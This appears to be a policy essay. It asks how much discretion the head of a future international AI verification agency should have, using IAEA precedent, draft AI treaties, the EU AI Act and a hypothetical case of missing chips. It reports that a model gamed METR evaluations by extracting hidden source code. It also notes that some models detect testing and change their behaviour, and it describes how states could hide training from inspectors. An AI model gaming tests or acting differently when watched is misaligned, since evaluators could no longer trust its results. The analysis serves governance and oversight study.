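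Gomes does not say who decides when non-compliance has become "sustained" or "serious". Whoever applied those adjectives would also be choosing the penalty, so the person drafting the report would have more influence than an IAEA Director General has when he writes "serious concern". Gomes also wants regional authorities, for example under the African Union or the Southeast Asian association ASEAN, to check compliance, settle disputes and adapt the standards to local rules. This would keep the countries that make the chips from running the whole system. But several authorities could easily treat similar conduct differently, as Goldschmidt thinks the IAEA's single Board has done.

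Gomes would make one penalty automatic rather than a matter of judgment. Chips would have to confirm their compliance at regular intervals, and a chip that missed its deadline would lose some of its capabilities without anyone having to report the lapse or vote on it. Stronger measures, such as slowing chips down remotely or revoking a licence, would require joint approval from several authorities. Gomes specifies more clearly who may impose a penalty than who may find a violation.

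*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) studies five security arrangements for lessons about AI, and deliberately leaves to future work which decisions an AI institution should make and how. It describes the IAEA's Director General mainly as a manager who also supplies reports. It says that the agency inspected Iran after 2002 and "found Iran to be in violation", which merges the inspectors' work with a decision that the Board took only in September 2005. Anyone who copied the IAEA from this description would miss the stage in between, when Director General Mohamed ElBaradei chose how to word his reports to the Board.

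Their study of the START treaties, which limited US and Russian nuclear arsenals, is more useful on this question. The two countries inspected each other and discussed complaints in a joint commission, and no neutral official reported to it. In a January 2023 report to Congress, the US State Department itself declared Russia in non-compliance, and Russia suspended its participation the following month. The commission decided by consensus, so it could not have ruled on the accusation without Russia's consent.

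### A council of two

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The United States and China would be the Council's only initial members, though it could admit others. The Council would make all "proactive" decisions by consensus, and each member could veto the technical body's decisions. According to the commentary, the Council emulates the IAEA's Board of Governors. However, its voting rule is much closer to that of the START commission.

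A party that suspected another of breaking the treaty would notify it and inform the Council and the head of the technical body. The accused party would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation did not satisfy the accuser, the Council could ask the technical body for documents, hold closed technical sessions or order a short-notice visit to a suspected site, known as a challenge inspection. The host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but it could reject individual inspectors and would face at most 20 such visits a year. The inspectors would give the Council only information relevant to the treaty.

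The Council would then decide whether there had been a violation. It could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that parties use force. It would act by consensus, and the articles on the Council and on disputes do not require an accused member to stand aside, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. Iraq had a seat on the IAEA Board in 1991 but could not stop the finding against it. China voted against the findings on North Korea in 1993, Syria in 2011 and Iran in 2025, and all three findings would have failed in a council that needed its consent.

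Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI, that no treaty would work without them, and that a small council can act quickly. Either government also seems unlikely to let a board of 35 states outvote it on its most sensitive computing centres. But under this arrangement, a finding of non-compliance would be hardest to obtain against the two states best able to build what the treaty forbids.

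The draft treaty uses numerical limits to reduce the need for judgment. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require advance approval for those above 10^22. Inspectors from the United States and China would be present at the site, and either could refuse approval. According to the commentary, numerical caps avoid disputes over how to interpret qualitative language. The treaty would also presume that unauthorised development beyond its limits was aimed at superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove intent, the subject of ElBaradei's controversial "no evidence" sentence in 2003.

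Numerical limits would not prevent all disputes, as the IAEA's dispute over North Korea's 60 grams showed. The treaty's ban on research is also qualitative, since it covers work that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence). A division of the technical body, with a representative from each party, would classify such work as controlled or prohibited. The article on research lets this division change the categories, subject to the Council members' veto, but does not specify how the representatives should reach agreement.

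### What the head of the technical body could decide

The Council would appoint the head of the technical body, also called the Director-General, for four years, renewable once, and could recall him. Wasil and colleagues write that a candidate for the IAEA post needs the support of two-thirds of the Board and the approval of the General Conference. If appointment and recall both require consensus, neither state could dismiss the head alone, but either could refuse him a second term.

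The proposed agency's Director-General would have much less control over information than the IAEA's. The technical body would have to pass everything it received or produced to the United States and China, and could not "filter or withhold" any of it. Both countries would also run their own verification. The Director-General therefore could not hold a matter back, as ElBaradei reportedly sometimes wished to. The articles on inspections and disputes do not mention a report signed by the Director-General. Governments would make the accusations, and inspection teams would report to the Council.

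The technical body's opinion would still have direct consequences in one situation. If it judged that its methods could not give "sufficient assurance" that AI hardware was free of prohibited uses, the owner would have to switch the hardware off. The test resembles the one in paragraph 19 of the IAEA's standard agreement, but the Council would not need to make a finding first. Under the draft treaty, a statement like Grossi's that he was unable to give assurance on Iran would therefore require the owner of a data centre to shut it down.

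Each Council member could veto that order, so the United States and China could protect their own data centres, while France or India would need one of them to intervene. The same expression of doubt would be close to a verdict for most countries but only advice for the United States and China.

The Director-General could also immediately change the limits on training, the size of computer cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if he thought waiting posed a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. An IAEA Director General can interpret an agreement severely or leniently, but he cannot change its terms, even temporarily.

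The technical body would test models that developers had trained within the limits and would normally give governments only a summary. It could release details to governments or the public if the Director-General judged that this might be needed to reduce the risk of human extinction. A Council member might try to veto a disclosure beforehand, but could not undo one already made. At the IAEA, the Board decides whether to make a report public.

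### Force without a finding

The treaty's enforcement article would let a party act alone if there was "credible evidence" that anyone was developing superintelligence in violation of the treaty, or was about to. The party could then take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military strikes. These actions would have to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and sanctions and other measures would come first except in emergencies. The party would publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions for stopping.

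A state could act without a prior finding of a violation. It would judge for itself whether the evidence was credible, and the Council would review the action afterwards. If the review required consensus, the Council could not condemn an American or Chinese strike without the consent of the government that had ordered it.

The commentary cites the Israeli and American attacks on Iran in June 2025 among its precedents. Under the draft treaty, a finding like the one the Board made the day before the Israeli attack would have no legal importance. Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines would persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They argue that explicit rules would deter violations better than silence and make abuse easier to recognise. The IAEA Statute contains no permission to attack,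 and states have bombed nuclear plants anyway.

The proposal's reasoning about deterrence is sound, but it would make a lot depend on the wording of technical reports. Grossi could deny in 2025 that his report was a basis for military action, but an official who wrote that evidence of prohibited training was "credible" would be using the word that the treaty sets as its condition for an attack.

### The European Union's qualified alerts

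The AI Act more clearly separates raising an alarm from deciding what to do about it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The Commission selects a scientific panel of independent experts to advise it. Under Article 90, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or qualifies as a model with systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts and give the panel's reasons.

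The second ground lets the panel ask for a judgment on a model that the numerical threshold alone would leave out of the systemic-risk class. As Gomes explains, the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, which places it in that class. The Commission can also include a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert.

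After an alert, the Commission "may" use its powers to investigate, but it is not obliged to, and it must first inform a committee of member states' representatives. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules on these models by demanding documents, evaluating a model, requiring corrective measures and, as a last resort, restricting a model or having it withdrawn from the market. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

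The EU AI Act uses a phrase similar to the IAEA's "serious concern". It lets the Commission require a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. The IAEA's phrase has no legal effect, but the Act's wording is a condition for issuing an order to a company, and the Court of Justice can review how the Commission applied it.

The panel has less power over the Commission than the IAEA's Director General has over the Board. The Board cannot use paragraphs 18 and 19 until he has reported, whereas the Commission can open a case by itself, so the panel could not protect a company by staying silent. Its choice of words also matters less, because the AI Office makes its own evaluation before the Commission acts. But an alert would be awkward to ignore, particularly if it became public. The arrangement works because the Commission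 has legal authority over companies that sell in the EU. No comparable authority exists over states, so drafters of international agreements have to bargain over votes and vetoes.

### Is the IAEA the right model?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and private companies develop much of it. It changes quickly and unpredictably, and experts disagree about its dangers.

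Belfield answers three versions of this criticism. The first is that governments agreed on the nuclear danger in 1957 but do not agree on AI. He replies that tests of advanced models will provide the missing evidence. The second is that AI is intangible. He replies that training it is a physical process, since the largest runs need enormous amounts of equipment and electricity. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips depend on one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control. The third is that the IAEA has failed. He disagrees because most assessments credit it with building consensus on safeguards and monitoring compliance.

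The reply about equipment is the strongest, but it depends on Belfield's stated assumption that progress will continue to require ever more computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, it would fall about 80-fold in four years, and a fixed threshold would miss models it was meant to catch. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research. Gomes also cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An agency that watched only large computing centres would not notice this.

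Gomes also relies on hardware. He argues that export controls have worked reasonably well for physical goods, but that the attempt to restrict encryption software in the 1990s failed because people could copy the software. He calls his use of the IAEA "functional and institutional, not literal". Hatz defends the comparison between nuclear technology and AI on different grounds, arguing that it can be useful even if the two are not closely alike. Researchers use it to find concepts, to learn from nuclear policies that would fail for AI, and to make ambitious proposals respectable.

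This defence is convincing for scholars, but an agency's founders need more because they have to choose particular rules. When they choose who judges compliance, the political differences between nuclear and AI oversight matter more than the technical ones, since somebody must decide what a refusal or an anomaly means whether inspectors count kilograms or computations. In 1946, before the IAEA existed, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to a study by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that Hatz reviews, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals would probably see an AI treaty that locked in one country's lead the same way.

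The United States and China could not raise that objection against each other in a council of two, but other states could raise it against both. Scher and colleagues expect other states to join for security and access to chips, under the influence of both powers and, if necessary, sanctions. The IAEA also gives its members a share in the judgment. Thirteen of the Board's seats go to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 members with regard to regional balance. Smaller states therefore get votes on a finding, but the mixed membership also produces the abstentions and divided majorities that a council of two is meant to avoid.

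## Would the head of an AI agency have the same discretion?

Someone would have to put the inspectors' results into words before governments in an AI agency could vote on them, whether 35 governments voted or only two. Much could depend on that wording. Suppose a treaty requires states to declare all their AI chips and forbids them to train large models in secret. One state declares 100,000 chips, but inspectors count 92,000 in its data centres.

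### Eight thousand missing chips

An advanced AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the missing 8,000 chips ran at half capacity, they would perform just over 10^25 operations in 30 days. The EU presumes that a model trained with that much computation poses systemic risk. Gomes notes that a developer can rebut this presumption, and that crossing the threshold brings extra duties but breaks no rule.

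Under an international treaty, how serious the same gap was would depend on the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits that four proposals would set for a single training run. Scher and colleagues would ban training from 10^24 operations, which the missing chips could reach in three days. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compute "pause button" that would stop training at 10^25, which would take the chips 29 days. The other two proposals would require a licence from 10^25 but prohibit training only at 10^27, which would take almost eight years.

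Missing chips also differ from missing uranium because the possible violation grows with time. A missing kilogram of uranium is still a kilogram a month later, but the 8,000 chips could perform another 10^25 operations each month. The IAEA can grade a shortfall by comparing it with a fixed "significant quantity". To set such a quantity for chips, an AI agency would also have to decide how long they might have been running, since 1,000 chips can do in eight months what 8,000 do in one.

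Chips may be missing for innocent reasons. The state may have scrapped broken ones, counted a delivery twice, or sold some without updating its records. But the chips may also have been smuggled. Gomes cites an American case in which a network used falsified shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips.

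The head of the agency could truthfully describe the same result in any of these ways:

| Key sentence of the report | Under a clause like paragraph 19 | Under an automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| "The agency has located 92,000 of the 100,000 declared chips and has not accounted for the rest." | The governors probably ask for an explanation. They could find that the agency is unable to verify, but would have to draw that conclusion themselves. | Sets off a trigger that counts missing chips or missing computing capacity. |
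| "The agency is not able to verify that no undeclared training took place." | Meets the legal condition, so the governors may make a finding at once. | Sets off a trigger that depends on the agency's assurance, however few chips are missing. |
| "The missing chips are a matter of serious concern." | No legal effect, though governors can repeat the phrase in a resolution. | Nothing, unless the treaty makes "serious concern" a condition. |

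The head of an AI agency with a clause like paragraph 19 would have much the same influence as an IAEA Director General. The head, too, could treat the gap as a bookkeeping error, write to the ministry, and not tell the governors until the ministry replied.

An automatic trigger would leave the head some of this freedom. Even if the treaty imposed a penalty whenever missing chips could perform 10^25 operations in a reporting period, somebody would have to calculate that figure. The 8,000 chips would fall just short of the threshold if the period were 28 days instead of 30, if the agency assumed that they ran at 40 per cent of capacity instead of 50, or if inspectors found another 300 of them in a storeroom. A head who wanted to spare the state could order one more day of counting. Outsiders would find this harder to notice and criticise than a choice between "breach" and "failure".

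The trigger would also penalize honest states. The inspectors noticed a gap only because the state had declared 100,000 chips. If it had declared 92,000 and hidden the rest from the start, the count would have matched. States would soon learn to declare fewer chips, unless the agency could find undeclared ones.

### Why "unable to verify" may be the normal result

Finding undeclared chips is the weakest part of the verification schemes proposed so far. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 10 megawatts, and that a site of that size is usually recognisable in satellite images by its cooling equipment. In the one study they rely on, an automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one in its sample. The missing 8,000 chips would draw about 8 megawatts at a single site. If they were split between eight buildings,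 each building would need the kind of cooling units found on hospitals and supermarkets. A hundred chips would fit in a 12-metre container.

Splitting the chips into small groups would slow training but not necessarily prevent it. Scher and Thiergart (2025) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that distributed training can combine many such groups for one large job. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its sites, nobody can rule out that it has some with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They concede that intelligence agencies may be able to detect more than open research suggests.

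Public records leave a similar gap worldwide. The research organisation Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, which would leave around a million, or one chip in twenty, unaccounted for. In the hypothetical state, one in twelve is missing, which is worse than the worldwide estimate, but the difference is too small to prove anything.

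Even if the chips turned up, inspectors might not be able to tell what the chips had computed. Uranium leaves traces, as it did at Turquzabad in Iran, but a state that had trained a forbidden model could copy its weights, the numbers that training produces, to a drive and wipe the chips before showing them to the agency. One calculation in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses a model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, these take up 140 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte drive, priced at $90 in the same calculation, could hold fourteen copies.

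If the state then hands over a model and says it trained nothing else, the agency would have to test what the model can do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that the IAEA's accountability rests on physical measurement, for which AI has no equivalent. Inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but an evaluation can only show that a model has a dangerous ability, not prove that it lacks one. Some models also recognise when they are being tested, with up to 80 per cent accuracy in research Rost cites, and change their behaviour. He concludes that unless this problem is solved, a copy of the IAEA would have the agency's form but not its basis for knowing anything.

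Rost's comparison slightly overstates what the IAEA can verify. The IAEA can measure declared material precisely, but it has never been able to prove that a state has no undeclared material. An AI agency would have the same problem to a much greater degree, because most states have little nuclear material to hide, while ordinary companies own thousands of AI chips.

Baker and colleagues are more hopeful. They describe six largely independent verification methods, three of them technical (security features inside chips, taps on connections between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use) and three involving people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence). They think each could eventually give meaningful evidence of compliance by itself. But the technical methods still need substantial research, without which states could probably get around them. Even a complete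 system would yield a probability, such as 90 per cent confidence that a state is complying, and methods based on random sampling may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise.

There is a good argument that the problem would shrink over time. Because so few companies make advanced chips and the equipment for them, Koopmanschap and Barten think an agency could follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and would have to search for hidden ones only when a state joined. If they are right, the agency would normally be unable to verify compliance in its first years, but this would become rarer as the untracked chips grew old. Progress in training methods makes the problem worse, however, because it lets fewer and older chips produce a dangerous model.

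Until then, the phrase could fit every state with a sizeable computing industry, and a governor would learn little from it. Suppose one state in twenty is violating the treaty and the agency always reports an inability to verify in those states. If it also uses the phrase for nine out of ten compliant states, a governor who reads it should raise their estimate of the probability of a violation from 5 per cent to only about 5.5. If it uses the phrase for one compliant state in ten, the estimate should rise to 34 per cent. The IAEA's phrase is informative because its Secretariat can tell most governments that their declared material has stayed in peaceful use.

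A phrase that applied to every state would increase the head's discretion. If the same words are true of thirty states, he can choose to use them in his reports on only three, and governors who want to act against a rival will always have a legal basis for doing so. The accused state could justifiably complain that the agency might have written the same about its accusers.

A report that says the agency was "not able to verify" something would be more useful if it gave the reason. Readers could then tell whether the state had refused access to two buildings, for example, or the agency's methods could not detect sites of that size. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could make refusal to cooperate a procedural violation in itself and also treat it as a sign of something worse. Blix's 1993 charge against North Korea rested on a refusal of this kind.

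### How AI evaluators word their doubts

Companies and testing organisations already have to report on AI models they cannot fully assess. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" that its unreleased model Astra had critical cyber capabilities. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its internal rules on dangerous abilities, a model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

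"Cannot rule out" is a double negative like the one in paragraph 19, and OpenAI acted on it before anyone had established whether Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model acted on its own. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it, so OpenAI was acting as if Astra might already have reached it. The press mostly distinguished correctly between a possible Critical rating and a confirmed one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company had not classified the model as Critical, and ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra*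 (2026) described the statement as a warning and not a final verdict.

OpenAI's wording changed as it collected evidence. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, after more tests, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets" the threshold. In those tests, Astra got a perfect score on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra used two previously unknown flaws while solving the new test. In assessments led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and gained full control of a protected operating system.

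OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to "meets" in 25 days, while the IAEA took two and a half years to move from "cannot be excluded" to "very likely" over Syria's reactor. OpenAI could test its own model at will, but Syria had cleared the site and refused the IAEA further visits. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" was also informative because it did not apply to every model. The company had assessed earlier ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High.

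The stronger word, "Critical", was also easier to write because it did not prevent the release. According to *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI decided for itself that its strengthened protections were sufficient and released Astra with them on 3 September. If "Critical" had barred OpenAI from selling the model, the company would have had a strong reason to stay with "cannot rule out", just as some governments in Vienna preferred "breach" to "non-compliance". The head of an AI agency would come under similar pressure from governments if one word in a report could close a data centre.

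OpenAI has also used wording that avoids a finding. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), it wrote that it was "treating" the models as High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. A reader cannot tell whether the company thought the models had reached that level or was only being careful. A month later, it wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had been "assessed at" the High threshold for cybersecurity. The safeguards were the same either way, so the ambiguity did little harm, but it would matter in a report about a state.

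METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had a different difficulty with GPT-5.6 Sol. It measures how long a task, in hours of skilled human work, a model can complete half the time. In its report of 26 June, METR (2026) explained that the model had cheated more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

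| Treatment of cheating | Estimated length of task | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR wrote that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. An agency head in that position might report only that the agency was unable to verify compliance. METR still judged that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and explained that it based this judgment on other test scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Readers could see both the failed measurement and the reasons for the conclusion, so they could reject the conclusion and still use the finding about the measurement. However, OpenAI had supplied the other test scores, which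 weakens the judgment.

The uncertainty was much greater than usual. In its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR gave a range of 75 to 350 minutes and called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement". A governor who saw only the verbal conclusions about the two models would not know that only one rested on a usable measurement.

### Rules that would narrow the head's choices

An AI treaty could include a scale of terms, each with a defined meaning and next step. The IAEA has only part of such a scale. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues suggest a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a precautionary pause in computing, and a partial penalty. For the missing chips, the agency would first ask for sales and scrap records, then recount at the sites with the largest gaps, and only then ask to examine what the other chips had been used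 for.

A pause would be of limited use here because the suspect chips are not in the declared data centres. It would assure the agency that nobody was using those data centres for a violation, and it would put pressure on the government, but switching off the 92,000 chips there would have a high economic cost and leave the 8,000 suspect chips running. An automatic rule would impose that cost every time, while an official with some discretion could see that the pause would not stop the suspect chips.

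The treaty could also require the head to state his confidence as a percentage. "The agency considers it 70 per cent likely that the chips are still in the country" is clearer than "serious concern", and governors can later check whether such estimates are usually right. But a number can settle a case more easily than an adjective can. If governors need only the balance of probabilities, as Carlson argues for the IAEA, an estimate of 55 per cent that a violation occurred would be enough for a finding, but one of 45 per cent would not. The officials who choose between those figures would have more power than ElBaradei had when he chose "breach". The treaty would have to prevent governors from dropping the number, as they dropped "very likely" from the finding on Syria.

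If an AI agency certified 50 states as compliant and was 90 per cent confident in each judgment, about five of them would be violating the treaty, assuming its estimates were accurate. Governments would have to accept this in advance, or the first violation discovered would discredit the other certificates.

A separate panel of experts could write the technical conclusions, and the agency's head could pass them on with his own comments. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but its members are the company's own leaders. With a separate panel at the IAEA, ElBaradei could still have told governors in 2003 that he saw "no evidence" of a weapons programme in Iran, but they would have known whether the specialists agreed. The panel should publish its disagreements, so that governors learn of doubts like those Goldschmidt reportedly had about the wording on Egypt.

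A panel would not remove discretion from a system of numerical limits either. Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer such limits to capability tests because tests miss dangers that nobody has thought of. But they accept that better training methods will make any fixed limit obsolete, so they would regularly convene experts to revise it. If the experts lowered the limit from 10^25 operations to 10^24, the time needed to break the treaty with the 8,000 chips would fall from 29 days to three. The choice of limit would affect more states than the wording of any report.

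The accused state should be able to answer before the governors vote. Iran had 12 days in 2025 to respond to claims that the agency had never put to it. If the state could produce scrap records for the missing chips, its reply might settle the matter in an afternoon. But if the chips were running, they could perform 1.7 × 10^24 operations in the five days that Scher and colleagues would allow for an explanation, more than the draft treaty permits for any training run. An AI agency would therefore have to let inspectors search while it waited for the state's reply.

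A state's right to reply to an AI agency's report should not include a right to approve it. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR said both sides understood this as a check for confidential information, and that it had not changed any conclusions as a result. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An agency could give a state a few days to mark confidential information, then publish the state's reply beside the report.

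How much the head's words matter also depends on the voting rule. In a council where the accused has a veto, even the most severe report changes nothing for that member. With a simple majority, as in Vienna, the report can influence a few hesitant governors. A treaty could also reverse the burden, so that the report's conclusion stands unless a majority votes against it. Only three governors voted against the finding on Iran in June 2025, and six against the one on Syria, so this rule would nearly always make the report final. It would solve the problem of reluctant governors, but only governments that completely trusted the head and the panel would accept it.

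Limiting the head to a single long term would address the suspicion that he writes to please the states that vote on reappointment. It would not have affected Amano's private assurances to American diplomats, which he gave before he took office, or the suspicion that Grossi wrote with his candidacy for UN Secretary-General in mind. A treaty could also bar the head from international posts for some years after leaving office, though this might discourage good candidates.

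### What the head should still decide

The best argument for discretion is that most discrepancies will be mistakes. An industry that buys, moves and discards chips by the hundred thousand will lose track of some. If every gap led to a public accusation, the agency would waste its authority on warehouse errors, and governments would stop volunteering information. The IAEA has avoided this by settling small problems quietly. Discretion also lets an agency deal with conduct the drafters did not foresee. Such conduct is likely because AI training methods change within months. And a government may explain in confidence what it would never explain in public, particularly if the chips are in a military facility.

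The best argument against giving the head of an AI agency the same discretion is that a violation could happen faster. IAEA Directors General have taken months or years over a case, which was tolerable because a state usually needs a long time to turn a suspicious plant into a weapon. If an AI agency's governors met quarterly, as the IAEA's do, the missing chips could perform three times 10^25 operations between two meetings. The training run might finish while the head was still waiting for clearer evidence. Uneven treatment would also be more damaging than at the IAEA, because the agency would have no measurement to explain why it had pursued one state and not another.

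These arguments concern different decisions, so a treaty could act on both. The need for speed is a reason to take away the head's control over timing. The agency could report any gap above an agreed number of chips to all governors within a day or two, as a count with no adjective, and inspectors could follow up without waiting for a vote. The likelihood of honest mistakes is a reason to let the head explain what the count probably means, alongside the panel's view and the state's reply. In the hypothetical case, the governors would quickly learn that 8,000 chips were missing, but the head would still decide whether to say he suspected a secret training run or a badly kept warehouse.
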